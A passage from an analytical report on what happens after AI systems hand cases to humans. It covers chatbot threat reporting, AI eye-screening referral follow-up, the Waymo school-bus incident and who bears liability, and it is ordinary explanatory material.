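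In the United States, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act permits disclosure but doesn't require it. The Tumbler Ridge judge also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

Canadians disagree about how far to follow the European example. The Government of British Columbia wants national reporting thresholds for AI companies. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) urged ministers to bring chatbots under planned online harms legislation. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, argues that voluntary promises such as OpenAI's need to be backed by enforceable duties. Experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urged caution, citing the risk of corporate and government surveillance. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told NPR that the only people checking the safety systems are "the same people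 who make money from it". That is a good argument for outside inspection even if Parliament sets no threshold, because an inspector could read a sample of the cases a company chose not to report.

### What automated reports do to investigators

Compulsory, automatic reporting can produce millions of reports a year, as it has in the American system for child sexual abuse material. Companies match uploaded files against lists of known images and send reports to NCMEC, a nonprofit organisation that passes them to police around the world. NCMEC received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. The total fell partly because companies could now bundle related reports.

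In 2023 NCMEC singled out 63,892 of these reports, fewer than 2 in every 1,000, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at technology companies, NCMEC and police forces for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Officers told them that they struggle to decide which reports to pursue first. Two reports can look similar when they arrive, and only one may lead to somebody who is abusing a child. Companies often leave out details that would help, such as whether a picture is a joke that thousands of people have shared.

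Police can also take longer to act on a report that nobody has checked. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images to known abuse material, but no Google employee had opened them. A federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. If an employee had spent a few minutes viewing the files first, the investigator could probably have opened them without waiting for a warrant.

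AI companies have added to the load. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority from Amazon, which had found the material in data for training AI. Amazon gave too little information about where the material came from for the police to act on the reports.

Police don't yet receive nearly this many reports of violent threats, and detecting threats is harder to automate because there is no list of known threats to match them against. If a law punished companies for every missed threat but never for a useless report, they would have good reason to report everything. A better law would also require a human to read each case before it is reported and state what makes the threat credible.

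### What the outside body owes once it has a report

On 5 January 2018 someone who knew Nikolas Cruz called the FBI's tip line to warn that he had guns and might shoot people at a school. The FBI later admitted that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and passed it to the Miami office, but did not. Forty days after the call, Cruz killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. The US government later settled with the families for about $127.5 million.

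American police generally have no legal duty to protect a particular person just because they have received a warning. In *Tarasoff*, the court let the parents sue the therapists but found that the campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. Under American law, a company can therefore in principle be liable for not calling the police, even if the police could have ignored the call.

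European human rights law requires more of the police. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and fail to take reasonable steps. A report under Article 18 may give them that knowledge. A vague report about an unnamed target probably wouldn't, which is another reason for companies to include all the relevant information they have.

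The police also have duties to the person reported. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (2022) obtained figures on 4,192 reports that NCMEC sent to the Irish police in 2020. The police confirmed 852 as child abuse material and found that 471 were not, but kept personal data from the false reports too. They may therefore still hold a file linking the name of someone they have cleared to child abuse. The police should delete that file or at least mark it clearly as a false report. They should also tell the company that the report was false, because it may have closed the person's account and may be the only one able to reopen it.

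When a police force receives a report of a threat of violence, it should confirm that it has the case, assign it to a named officer and decide quickly whether somebody needs to visit. OpenAI's promised point of contact with the Canadian police could make that confirmation easier. It would be more useful if the police could also use it to ask whether the user had opened a new account, and to tell the company which of its reports had been worth sending.

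## When the work is complete

Whoever hands over a case, whether to a police force, a bank's investigators or an eye clinic, has to decide when to stop following it. Depending on its standard for closure, an organisation might close the case once it has sent the referral, once someone has seen the person, or once someone has resolved the problem.

| Standard | Positive eye test | Chatbot user at risk of suicide | What may still be wrong |
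|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The practice sends a referral to an eye clinic | The chatbot shows a crisis line's number | The person never goes or never calls |
| Seen | A specialist examines the patient | The user talks to a trained counsellor | Nobody carries out what the specialist or counsellor recommends |
| Resolved | The specialist rules out disease, or the patient gets the treatment she needs | The user is safe and has further care if he needs it | The problem may come back |

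Referrals are easy to count, and the deployer controls how many are sent. California will get this kind of figure when chatbot companies report how many crisis notifications they issued. The REACH VET figures also include the share of veterans whom staff reached.

The resolved standard is closest to what the patient wants, but it is hard to use because treatment can take years and depends on other organisations, and diabetes can damage an eye again after successful treatment. If a primary-care practice kept each file open until nothing more could go wrong, it would never close any.

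When a case is resolved also depends on why the AI system handed it over. If the system couldn't read the picture, the work can't end until someone knows whether the patient has the disease. If the system raised a false alarm, the work ends when the specialist rules out the disease and tells the patient.

### One screening programme under three standards

In *Adherence to ophthalmology referral, treatment and follow-up after diabetic retinopathy screening*, Bresnick, Cuadros and colleagues reviewed the records of 6,046 patients with diabetes at a large US county hospital's primary-care clinics, which screened by telemedicine between 2012 and 2017. They don't mention an AI system, but a positive result creates the same follow-up work whether a person or an AI system reads the image. Screening found 408 patients with sight-threatening retinopathy.

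| What happened | Share of the 408 patients |
|---|---|
| Screening led to a recommended referral | 100% |
| Patient saw an ophthalmologist within the recommended time | 5% |
| Within twice the recommended time | 15% |
| Within a year | 51% |
| Patient started treatment that the ophthalmologist had recommended | 28% |

The programme's patients were seen within a year in only half of cases, and almost never on time. If every recommendation led to a referral, the programme would still have a perfect record under a standard that required only that referrals be sent, not that patients be seen.

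The 28% figure for patients who started treatment understates how many cases the programme resolved, because ophthalmologists recommended treatment for only about half of the patients. Adding those who needed none would roughly double the figure. But starting treatment does not complete a patient's care, and only 41% of those who started kept all their follow-up appointments, or roughly one in nine of everyone referred.

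Most of the patients who dropped out did so before the first appointment. Once an ophthalmologist had recommended treatment, 94% of patients started it. A manager at this hospital would therefore have gained much more by getting people to the eye clinic than by persuading them to accept treatment.

Other programmes lose patients at the same point. In *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening at the point of care*, 29% of patients with a positive picture went to the retina specialist. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *DR screening alone unlikely to promote follow up* describes a publicly funded US clinic where a third of screened patients returned for the recommended visit, and after two years only half had had an eye examination. Those patients had access to low-cost care, so price can't be the whole explanation.

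### Whether an AI result brings more people in

Software such as IDx-DR can report a result while the patient is still in the building. The ACCESS trial, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), tested whether this helps. It randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a Johns Hopkins children's diabetes centre to one of two groups. One group had the AI eye test on the spot. The other got a referral to an eye-care provider, with a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered and a handout on how to arrange it.

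All 81 people in the AI group completed their test, and 25 had a positive result. A coordinator told them the result straight away and gave them scripted advice about follow-up. Within six months, 16 of the 25 (64%) had seen an eye-care provider, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group.

Those two percentages describe different situations. The control figure is attendance after a general referral. Nobody in that group had just heard that their eyes might be damaged, and none of the 18 who went turned out to have the disease. A teenager with a positive result has a much better reason to attend. The trial therefore supports testing people first and referring those who need it, but it can't show that people are more likely to act on a positive result from an AI system than on one from a doctor.

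Eye-care providers also saw about as many young people from each group, 16 and 18. The AI test mainly changed which ones came.

Even among the 25, many were probably healthy. A retina specialist reread all the pictures, partly because the software isn't authorised for people this young, and Wolf and colleagues used those readings to estimate the software's accuracy. At that accuracy, about 10 of the 25 had the disease. The 64% attendance rate doesn't show how many of those 10 got to an eye-care provider. It could be anywhere from one, if all nine who stayed away had the disease, to all 10, if none of the nine did. With so few people, the rate itself is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 43% to 81%).

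A larger trial in Tanzania avoids this problem. According to its protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, the researchers planned to enrol 2,364 people and count attendance only among those who truly had disease that needed a referral.

### The Rwandan trial and the pooled evidence

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda was a fairer comparison than ACCESS, because all 275 participants had a positive AI result (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026, *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*). Half the patients, chosen at random, got the AI's result immediately, with a colour-coded report. The others waited three to five days for a human to grade their pictures, then got their results by text message and phone. Attendance was 51.5% in the immediate group and 39.6% in the delayed group.

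The difference of 12 percentage points only just reached statistical significance, so the true effect could be close to zero. Some of the difference may also come from how people received their results, since a report handed over at a clinic is harder to ignore than a text message. Almost half of those who got their results immediately still didn't go.

Leigh and colleagues combined six studies, including these two. People in the AI-assisted pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend as people in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), or about one extra visit for every four people referred. But the results varied across the studies far more than chance would explain (I² = 91.9%), and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

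| Study | How the researchers made the comparison | What the comparison group got | Attended, AI group | Attended, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, US | Random assignment | General referral | 64% | 22% |
| RAIDERS, Rwanda | Random assignment | Result after 3–5 days | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Primary care, US | Earlier patients | General referral | 55.4% | 18.7% |
| University eye institute, US | Before and after | Human grading at a distance | 35.5% | 12.0% |
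| China | Six weeks of each method in turn | Human grading | 77.8% | 58.4% |
| Thailand | Alternating weeks | Human grading by nurses | 89.1% | 70.9% or 77.3% |

Leigh and colleagues give both figures for the Thai comparison group in different parts of the paper. With the higher figure, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The largest gains, 42 and 37 percentage points, came from the two American studies that replaced a general referral for everyone with a targeted one. In the other four studies, where the comparison group was also screened, gains ranged from about 12 to 24 points. Several programmes changed the follow-up as well as how images were read. The American primary-care clinic phoned patients within two weeks to arrange the visit, the Thai programme sent text reminders, and the Chinese programme gave patients a report with treatment advice.

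For these reasons, Leigh and colleagues credit the redesigned care pathways as well as the technology. They note that a human grader on site could also give an immediate result. A clinic that buys the software but posts the results two weeks later has little reason to expect the same improvement.

The timing of a programme's attendance count also matters. In the American primary-care study, attendance in the AI group was 32.6% after three months and 55.4% after twelve. A clinic that closed its files at three months would have given up on many people who later attended. But for some of them, a later visit may not be soon enough, so a twelve-month figure alone can hide dangerous delays.

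All six studies measured attendance, which is the seen standard. The pooled result doesn't show whether more people got treatment or kept their sight.

### From a good test to a treated patient

Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy that needs treatment, and a test detects 90% of them. If 64% of those detected see a specialist, as in ACCESS, then 58% of the 1,000 see one (0.90 × 0.64 = 0.576). The table adds the county hospital's rates for starting treatment and keeping later appointments.

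| Step | Share who continue | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Have disease that needs treatment | | 1,000 |
| The test finds it | 90% | 900 |
| They see a specialist | 64% | 576 |
| They start treatment | 94% | 541 |
| They keep all later appointments | 41% | 222 |

So a test that detects 90% of cases leads to treatment for 54% of the people who need it, and to complete follow-up for 22%. The example combines figures from young people in Baltimore and patients at a county hospital, so the results of a real programme may differ. It also assumes that people with the disease attend at the same rate as everyone with a positive result, that the specialist recommends treatment to all of them, and that nobody the test misses gets care another way.

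The calculation is still useful for deciding what to improve. A perfect test would bring 64 more people to a specialist, while raising attendance from 64% to 80% would bring 144 more. The better investment depends on what each improvement costs, and a developer's accuracy figures alone aren't enough to choose between them.

Economists often leave this step out. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* found that most of the cost-effectiveness studies it reviewed either assumed equal attendance with and without AI or had no attendance figure. The review argues that this may understate the value of AI screening, since AI seems to improve attendance. That may be right when comparing AI with human grading, but a model that assumes a specialist sees everyone who tests positive will overstate the benefit of either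 method.

### Where cases go missing

An attendance rate depends on how the organisation counts people it can't trace. Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, tested AI screening at five Australian clinics and referred 28 people. Three months later they phoned each person up to three times and reached 15. Nine said they had attended, which is 60% of those reached but 32% of those referred.

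The researchers report this as 60% attendance. Attendance among everyone referred was 32%, or 79% if all 13 people they couldn't reach had gone. In ACCESS, Wolf and colleagues cautiously counted people they couldn't reach as not having attended. Programmes that use different rules can't compare their percentages.

The gap was wider at a South African health centre, where an optometrist examined patients and read pictures of their eyes, which an AI system also read. The optometrist referred 79 people to a hospital, but *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* (Zulu, Ngassa Piotie and colleagues, 2025) reports outcomes for only 25 of them by the end of the study. It is not known whether the other 54 received care.

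Malpractice claims show some of the places where cases go wrong. CRICO, which insures the Harvard medical community, analysed outpatient cases from 2011 to 2016 in which patients alleged a missed or delayed diagnosis. The table compares CRICO's own cases with those in Candello, its larger benchmarking system.

| Contributing factor | CRICO (175 cases) | Candello (2,919 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Management of a referral | 13% | 21% |
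| Doctor's follow-up with the patient | 21% | 18% |
| Patient's compliance with the follow-up plan | 14% | 17% |
| Communication between providers | 12% | 12% |
| Test results reaching the provider | 4% | 5% |

A case can have several factors, so the rows don't add up to a total. The figures also don't measure how often referrals fail, because most failures never lead to a claim. Still, problems with getting a result to the doctor were much less common in these cases than problems with what people did afterwards, so delivering messages better would address only a small part of the failures.

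CRICO illustrates the danger with an invented case. A hospital scan shows a suspicious patch on a 74-year-old man's lung, and his primary-care doctor refers him to a lung specialist. The specialist recommends further follow-up, but the primary-care doctor never learns of it. She sees the man regularly for four years, until he is diagnosed with advanced lung cancer. Her work ended with the referral under the sent standard, or with the specialist's examination under the seen standard. Neither standard would have prompted her to ask what the specialist had recommended.

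### Keeping track of recommended follow-up

CRICO, an insurer, suggests that practices keep a procedure for identifying outstanding referrals, book the appointment before the patient leaves, and make both the patient and the care team aware of the specialist's report. CRICO says nobody should treat this advice as a standard of care, and it gives no figures on how many missed diagnoses such a procedure prevents.

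The advice fits the evidence on scan alerts at the US veterans' hospital, where some patients did not get timely follow-up even after a clinician had opened the alert. So a tracking system has to record whether the recommended scan or visit took place.

Somebody also has to track whether patients attend their referrals. *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models* (Chauhan, Vale and colleagues, 2025) points out that without a way to track attendance, doctors often don't know what happened to the patients they referred. In the paper's trial in Punjab, which included AI screening at people's homes, the researchers gave the hospitals the participant numbers and diagnoses of the people to expect. After a month, a field investigator phoned participants up to three times to ask whether they had gone. For the 200 people in the standard-care group, this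 took 17 days. A clinic that screens thousands of people a year would need to budget for that work, although electronic booking records could reduce it.

### Who must act when the person doesn't attend

Suppose a practice refers a bus driver to an eye clinic after a positive eye test, and she doesn't go. The practice, the clinic and the driver could each expect one of the others to follow up.

The practice still owns the case if the clinic never accepted the referral. If the clinic accepted it and booked a time, the clinic owns the case and is the first to know that the patient missed the appointment. The clinic might then want to return the case to the practice, which knows her better, but it still owns the case until the practice agrees to take her back.

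The practice often has the better chance of reaching the patient. At the county hospital, most patients who missed their first ophthalmology appointment kept coming back for other medical care. A nurse checking their blood sugar could have asked about the eye clinic if the record had shown that the visit was still outstanding.

CRICO recommends a redundant system that involves the whole care team, including the patient, though one person still has to be responsible for the case. The driver has a part because nobody else can attend for her. But a missed visit doesn't necessarily mean she has turned down care, because she may not know she needs it. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (Ansari, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons patients gave in the study at the American university eye institute, including language problems, difficulty with scheduling,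 fear of the diagnosis, and not knowing that they needed more care.

Some obstacles come more from the service than from the patient. *From Algorithm to Care* cites a glaucoma programme in Odisha, India, which didn't use AI to select patients. Of the people it referred from community settings, 58% attended the further examination, compared with 96% of those it referred within the base hospital. People already at the hospital had managed the journey once, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a programme that can examine people on the same day in the same building will have far fewer of them to follow up.

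### Repeated contact and the right to decline

Reminders and practical help increase attendance. *Eye care interventions that reduce access inequities* describes a randomised trial in rural China in which two text messages in the week of the appointment raised attendance from 14.0% to 42.9%. *From Algorithm to Care* reports that in New York, 51.8% of people attended an eye examination when someone helped them arrange their care, compared with 38.1% under usual care. In each trial, about half the people who received this support still didn't attend.

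A second call takes little effort, and it is worth making because early retinopathy often has no symptoms. A patient who sees well may reasonably put off the visit, and by the time she notices a problem, treatment may help her less.

But an adult who understands the risk is entitled to refuse, and repeated calls can turn into pressure. They can also reveal a diagnosis to whoever answers the phone, and they take up time that staff could spend on people who want help. One of the South African patients refused cataract surgery for fear of going blind afterwards. A surgeon could discuss that fear and explain how likely blindness is with and without the operation. If the patient still refuses, more calls are unlikely to do them any good.

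None of this evidence establishes how many times to try to reach a patient before closing the case. The Australian and Indian researchers both stopped at three calls, but they were calling to find out who had attended and didn't test whether a fourth call would have brought anyone in. The number of attempts should presumably depend on the urgency of the finding, since a patient who may lose her sight within months has more to lose from an early closure than one with mild disease.

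Whatever limit a programme chooses, its records should distinguish a patient who declined from one nobody reached. If the bus driver never answers the phone, the practice may have to stop calling, but it shouldn't record that she refused. Whoever next sees her about her diabetes can then tell her about the result and ask what she wants to do.

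## Who answers for a deferral that goes wrong

Suppose an AI eye test can't read the images of a patient's eyes. A nurse at the practice is meant to book the patient an appointment with a specialist but doesn't, and two years later the patient loses the sight in one eye. The nurse had the duty to book the appointment, but the practice manager had given her 600 other cases that month and knew she couldn't finish them.

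Being **answerable** means having to explain afterwards what went wrong and accept the consequences. The manager may have more to answer for than the nurse, even though he never had to book the appointment. The consequences take several forms, each with its own test.

| | The test | Who applies it | What might happen here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Did this person act wrongly, given what they knew and could do? | Anyone, including the patient | The patient blames the manager more than the nurse |
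| Legal liability | Does the law make this person or company pay, or punish them? | A court or regulator | The practice pays damages |
| Professional discipline | Is this person fit to go on doing the job? | An employer or licensing body | The nurse has to retrain |

Legal liability and blame can differ. A company may have to pay for a harm that nobody there could reasonably have prevented, and a nurse who should have told someone she was falling behind may deserve some blame without owing the patient any money.

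### A wrong answer in Austin

Just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first.

According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other cars had passed the school bus when a Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A sixth vehicle followed it. Nobody was hurt.

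These findings date from March 2026 and were still preliminary in September. CBS News reported in January that the inquiry could take 12 to 14 months (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*), so a final report may come in early 2027. The report will address the probable cause and recommend improvements, but the NTSB cannot enforce safety rules (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

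Waymo already knew that its cars had a problem with school buses. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November 2025. According to CBS News, the school district asked Waymo not to drive while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, eight weeks before the car sent its query.

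In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether that update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents came after the update. NHTSA must be counting incidents beyond those ticketed in Austin, since the district had issued only 25 tickets by March, most of them for violations in the autumn. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

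### Whether the assistant made the final decision

It is tempting to blame the person who typed "No". The argument would run like this:

1. The car was unsure, so it asked a human.
2. The human answered, and the car acted on the answer.
3. Whoever makes the final decision is responsible for the result.
4. The remote assistant is therefore responsible.

Step 3 is reasonable only if the person had the facts, enough time, the authority to decide and a real alternative. An owner needs much the same things to finish a case.

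The NTSB hasn't published what the assistant could see. If the screen clearly showed flashing lights, answering "No" was careless, but a dark or badly framed picture would be a good excuse. The question was also poorly worded. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car couldn't tell which.

It seems unlikely that the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection, two possibilities raised in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo requires its assistants to hold driving licences. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the typical one-way delay to its US centres at about 0.15 seconds, which is too short to matter much with a bus that is standing still.

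The car had already stopped, so it could have waited for a careful answer. But Waymo evaluates its assistants partly on how long they take, according to its letter to Markey. His office published that letter in the same file as a driverless truck company's reply, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Assistants usually answer within seconds, and one who knows that a manager is timing them may not check their answer.

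**Authority.** Waymo describes its assistants' answers as advice that the driving system can use or reject. If so, the assistant didn't make the final decision, and the argument fails at step 3. A company that tells a senator its staff only advise the driving system can't consistently say they made the decision when a car breaks the law.

In practice, though, the answer seems to have determined what the car did. Markey's office thinks the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The problem may be limited to advice the car can't check. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but this car requested help with something it couldn't interpret itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

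The assistant could have answered "Yes", which should have kept the car where it was and caused a short delay. This is the best argument for blaming the assistant. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, argue that we hold people responsible when they had normal abilities and acted in normal circumstances, and may excuse them when exceptional circumstances left them unable to do what they should. An assistant with a clear picture and no unusual pressure would have no such excuse.

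So the assistant may deserve some blame, depending on what was on the screen. But even a careless answer doesn't excuse whoever wrote a confusing question, or the managers who kept the cars running near school buses after 19 recorded violations.

Waymo's defence is that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and most of the vehicles that passed this bus weren't Waymo's. Automated-driving expert Philip Koopman disputes the comparison in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, where he roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses might be ten times worse than that of human drivers. Nobody has settled which of them is right. But Waymo had options that the assistant didn't. As Koopman points out, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

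### Who got the ticket

In Texas, a company pays for a traffic violation whether or not the assistant was careless. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205*, from 2017, the owner of the driving system is the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. Under a newer law, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the driving system itself is the operator, but any ticket goes to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run it. Austin mails its school-bus tickets to the registered owner, and Waymo paid each of them on time, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). A district official takes the payments as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing.

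Waymo itself disciplines the assistant. Its letter describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining before the assistant can handle live requests again. This is a sensible precaution and need not imply blame. But if Waymo only retrained the assistant, the next one would get the same confusing question.

### The moral crumple zone

The Michigan assistant could become what Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses at Duke, calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a person can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had limited control over the failure. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

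One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Much of the blame went to the operators, who had misjudged what was happening in the reactor. But a light on their control panel had misled them. It showed that the system had signaled a valve to close, but the valve was still open.

A fatal crash in Arizona shows how legal blame can fall on one person. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB had found that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers contributed to the crash.

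Vasquez was partly to blame, because she had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. Elish's idea gives investigators a reason to ask who controlled what, but it doesn't mean the nearest human did nothing wrong.

Deferral makes this kind of scapegoating easier because it leaves a record of a human's answer just before the harm. For example, a bank that gives a loan officer three minutes per file can later use her signature on every refusal to blame her for the decisions.

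### Whether there is a responsibility gap

In a moral crumple zone, one person gets too much of the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried that in some cases nobody could fairly get any. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A system that learns from data follows rules that its programmers didn't write, and it may go on changing in use.
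3. For some of its behaviour, neither the programmer nor the operator has enough control.
4. Nobody can justly be held responsible for that behaviour.

Verdicchio and Perin accept much of the second step and describe such systems as black boxes, but they reject the conclusion. They argue that only humans can be responsible, because responsibility requires both the freedom to decide and an awareness that the decision is one's own. People must therefore create the conditions for managing the risks of AI, and answer for what goes wrong. Verdicchio and Perin also cite scholars who warn that making AI systems responsible would let the people behind them avoid responsibility.

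Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design a technology and set rules for it. They can therefore refuse to use a system that nobody will answer for. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding someone responsible can mean several things, including demanding an explanation. A company can owe an explanation for an error it didn't foresee.

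These replies are convincing about answerability and legal liability, which people can assign in advance, but less convincing about blame. If a well-tested system fails in a way that no reasonable engineer could have expected, a law can require the developer to pay damages even though the developer isn't to blame.

The Austin case is different because Waymo knew from months of tickets that its cars sometimes passed stopped school buses, even if it could not have predicted what its car would do on East Oltorf Street that morning. Step 1 is too strict if it requires a company to predict each individual error. Knowing that a type of error keeps happening is enough to create a duty to act.

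### What the current rules say

The rules on who answers differ between countries and industries, and several aren't yet in force.

| Rule | Who mainly answers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU's revised Product Liability Directive | Developer | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system, and the licensed operator | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
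| EU AI Act, duties on human oversight | Developer and deployer | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Texas's 2025 law on automated vehicles | Vehicle's owner or the authorised company | Authorisation compulsory since 28 May 2026 |
| Medical negligence law in England | The professional, and usually the hospital as employer | In force |
| American Medical Association (AMA) policy | Developer of an autonomous AI system, for its errors | A professional body's position, not law |

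### Making the developer pay

The developer knows the most about how its system fails and can fix a fault for every user at once. It can also insure itself and spread the cost across all its customers, whereas the same cost might bankrupt a single clinic.

The revised EU directive fits this reasoning. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if it took all reasonable care. Suppose a hospital's AI system reports "no disease" on a scan so blurred that the system should have deferred. An injured patient would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect harmed her. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once she shows that it is likely.

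Article 13 prevents the developer from reducing its liability to the patient by blaming a doctor who also missed the disease, although the developer may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't help a plumber who wrongly loses a mortgage.

American law is less settled. Of British Columbia's two main claims against OpenAI, for example, the product claim requires evidence about how ChatGPT works, and the negligence claim requires evidence about whether the company acted with reasonable care. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot, but the parties settled before a jury decided them.

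The AMA holds that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for its failures and misdiagnoses, and that they should accept that liability, for instance by carrying medical liability insurance. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has said that the company does so.

Under the AMA's policy, a developer that has to pay for wrong answers but not for cases passed to a human could save money by making its system defer more often. Clinics would then have more unreadable pictures to follow up, and a patient whom nobody followed up could not complain of a misdiagnosis. Developers should therefore also answer for a system that defers far more often than they promised.

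### Making the deployer pay

The deployer decides how many reviewers to employ, how long they have for each case and what happens when they fall behind, and it can stop the service. A developer can't see, for example, that a hospital has one radiologist on duty at night. The distinction between developer and deployer matters little in Austin because Waymo is both, but a hospital usually buys its software from someone else.

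Britain's Automated Vehicles Act separates two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the developer or carmaker, answers for how the car drives. If a journey doesn't require anyone on board who could take over, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with problems. The authorities can fine a company that breaches its duties or require it to put things right.

Cars that still need somebody in the driver's seat come under a different part of the Act. That person can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If the car issues a transition demand, they lose this immunity once the time for taking over has passed. The Act therefore moves responsibility to the human at a precise moment, after a warning rather than as soon as the system gets into trouble.

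Britain also has a way to compensate victims before anyone has settled who was at fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

In many other industries, the deployer pays because it is the employer. English and American courts generally hold employers liable for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Liability is harder to settle when the workers are contractors. Waymo oversees its assistants in the Philippines through vendor companies but also supervises them directly, so an injured person might have to argue about whose staff the assistants were.

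The EU AI Act will add fines for breaches such as assigning human oversight to people who lack the competence, training or authority for it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. The fines go to the authorities, so an injured person still has to sue under other laws.

A regulator can also take away a deployer's permission to operate. Before the new Texas rules took effect, Koopman noted that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo had faced no visible consequence from the state. Texas can now suspend or restrict a company's authorisation if its vehicles have caused serious injury or are likely to. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* warns the department is unlikely to act in less serious cases. Passing a bus while children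 are boarding seems likely to injure someone eventually, but the department would have to be willing to act before anyone is hurt.

Deployers can fairly object that a small clinic can't inspect a model or discover a fault that the developer has kept quiet about, but the clinic can count its unreviewed cases.

### Making the professional pay

Patients trust doctors partly because doctors have something to lose if they are careless. If only companies were held responsible, a reviewer could approve whatever the AI proposed without personal risk. A doctor who accepts a case also knows things about the patient that the developer and the hospital's managers don't.

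Under English law, a doctor isn't negligent if she acts in a way that a responsible body of medical opinion would support (*Bolam*, 1957), provided that the opinion withstands logical analysis (*Bolitho*, 1997). The test applies whether the case came from a colleague or a machine. A doctor who receives an "insufficient quality" result and does nothing would have trouble finding responsible medical opinion to support her. One who relies on a well-tested system in the usual way, and has no reason to doubt the result, would have a much better defence.

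The courts have considered who is liable when one person defers to another. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings misleading. He asked a more senior doctor to check, and the senior doctor missed the mistake. In 1986 the Court of Appeal held that the junior doctor had met his duty by asking for help, and that the senior doctor had been negligent. Two judges added that a health authority could be liable for failing to provide doctors who had enough skill and experience. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on whether the oxygen had caused the baby's blindness.

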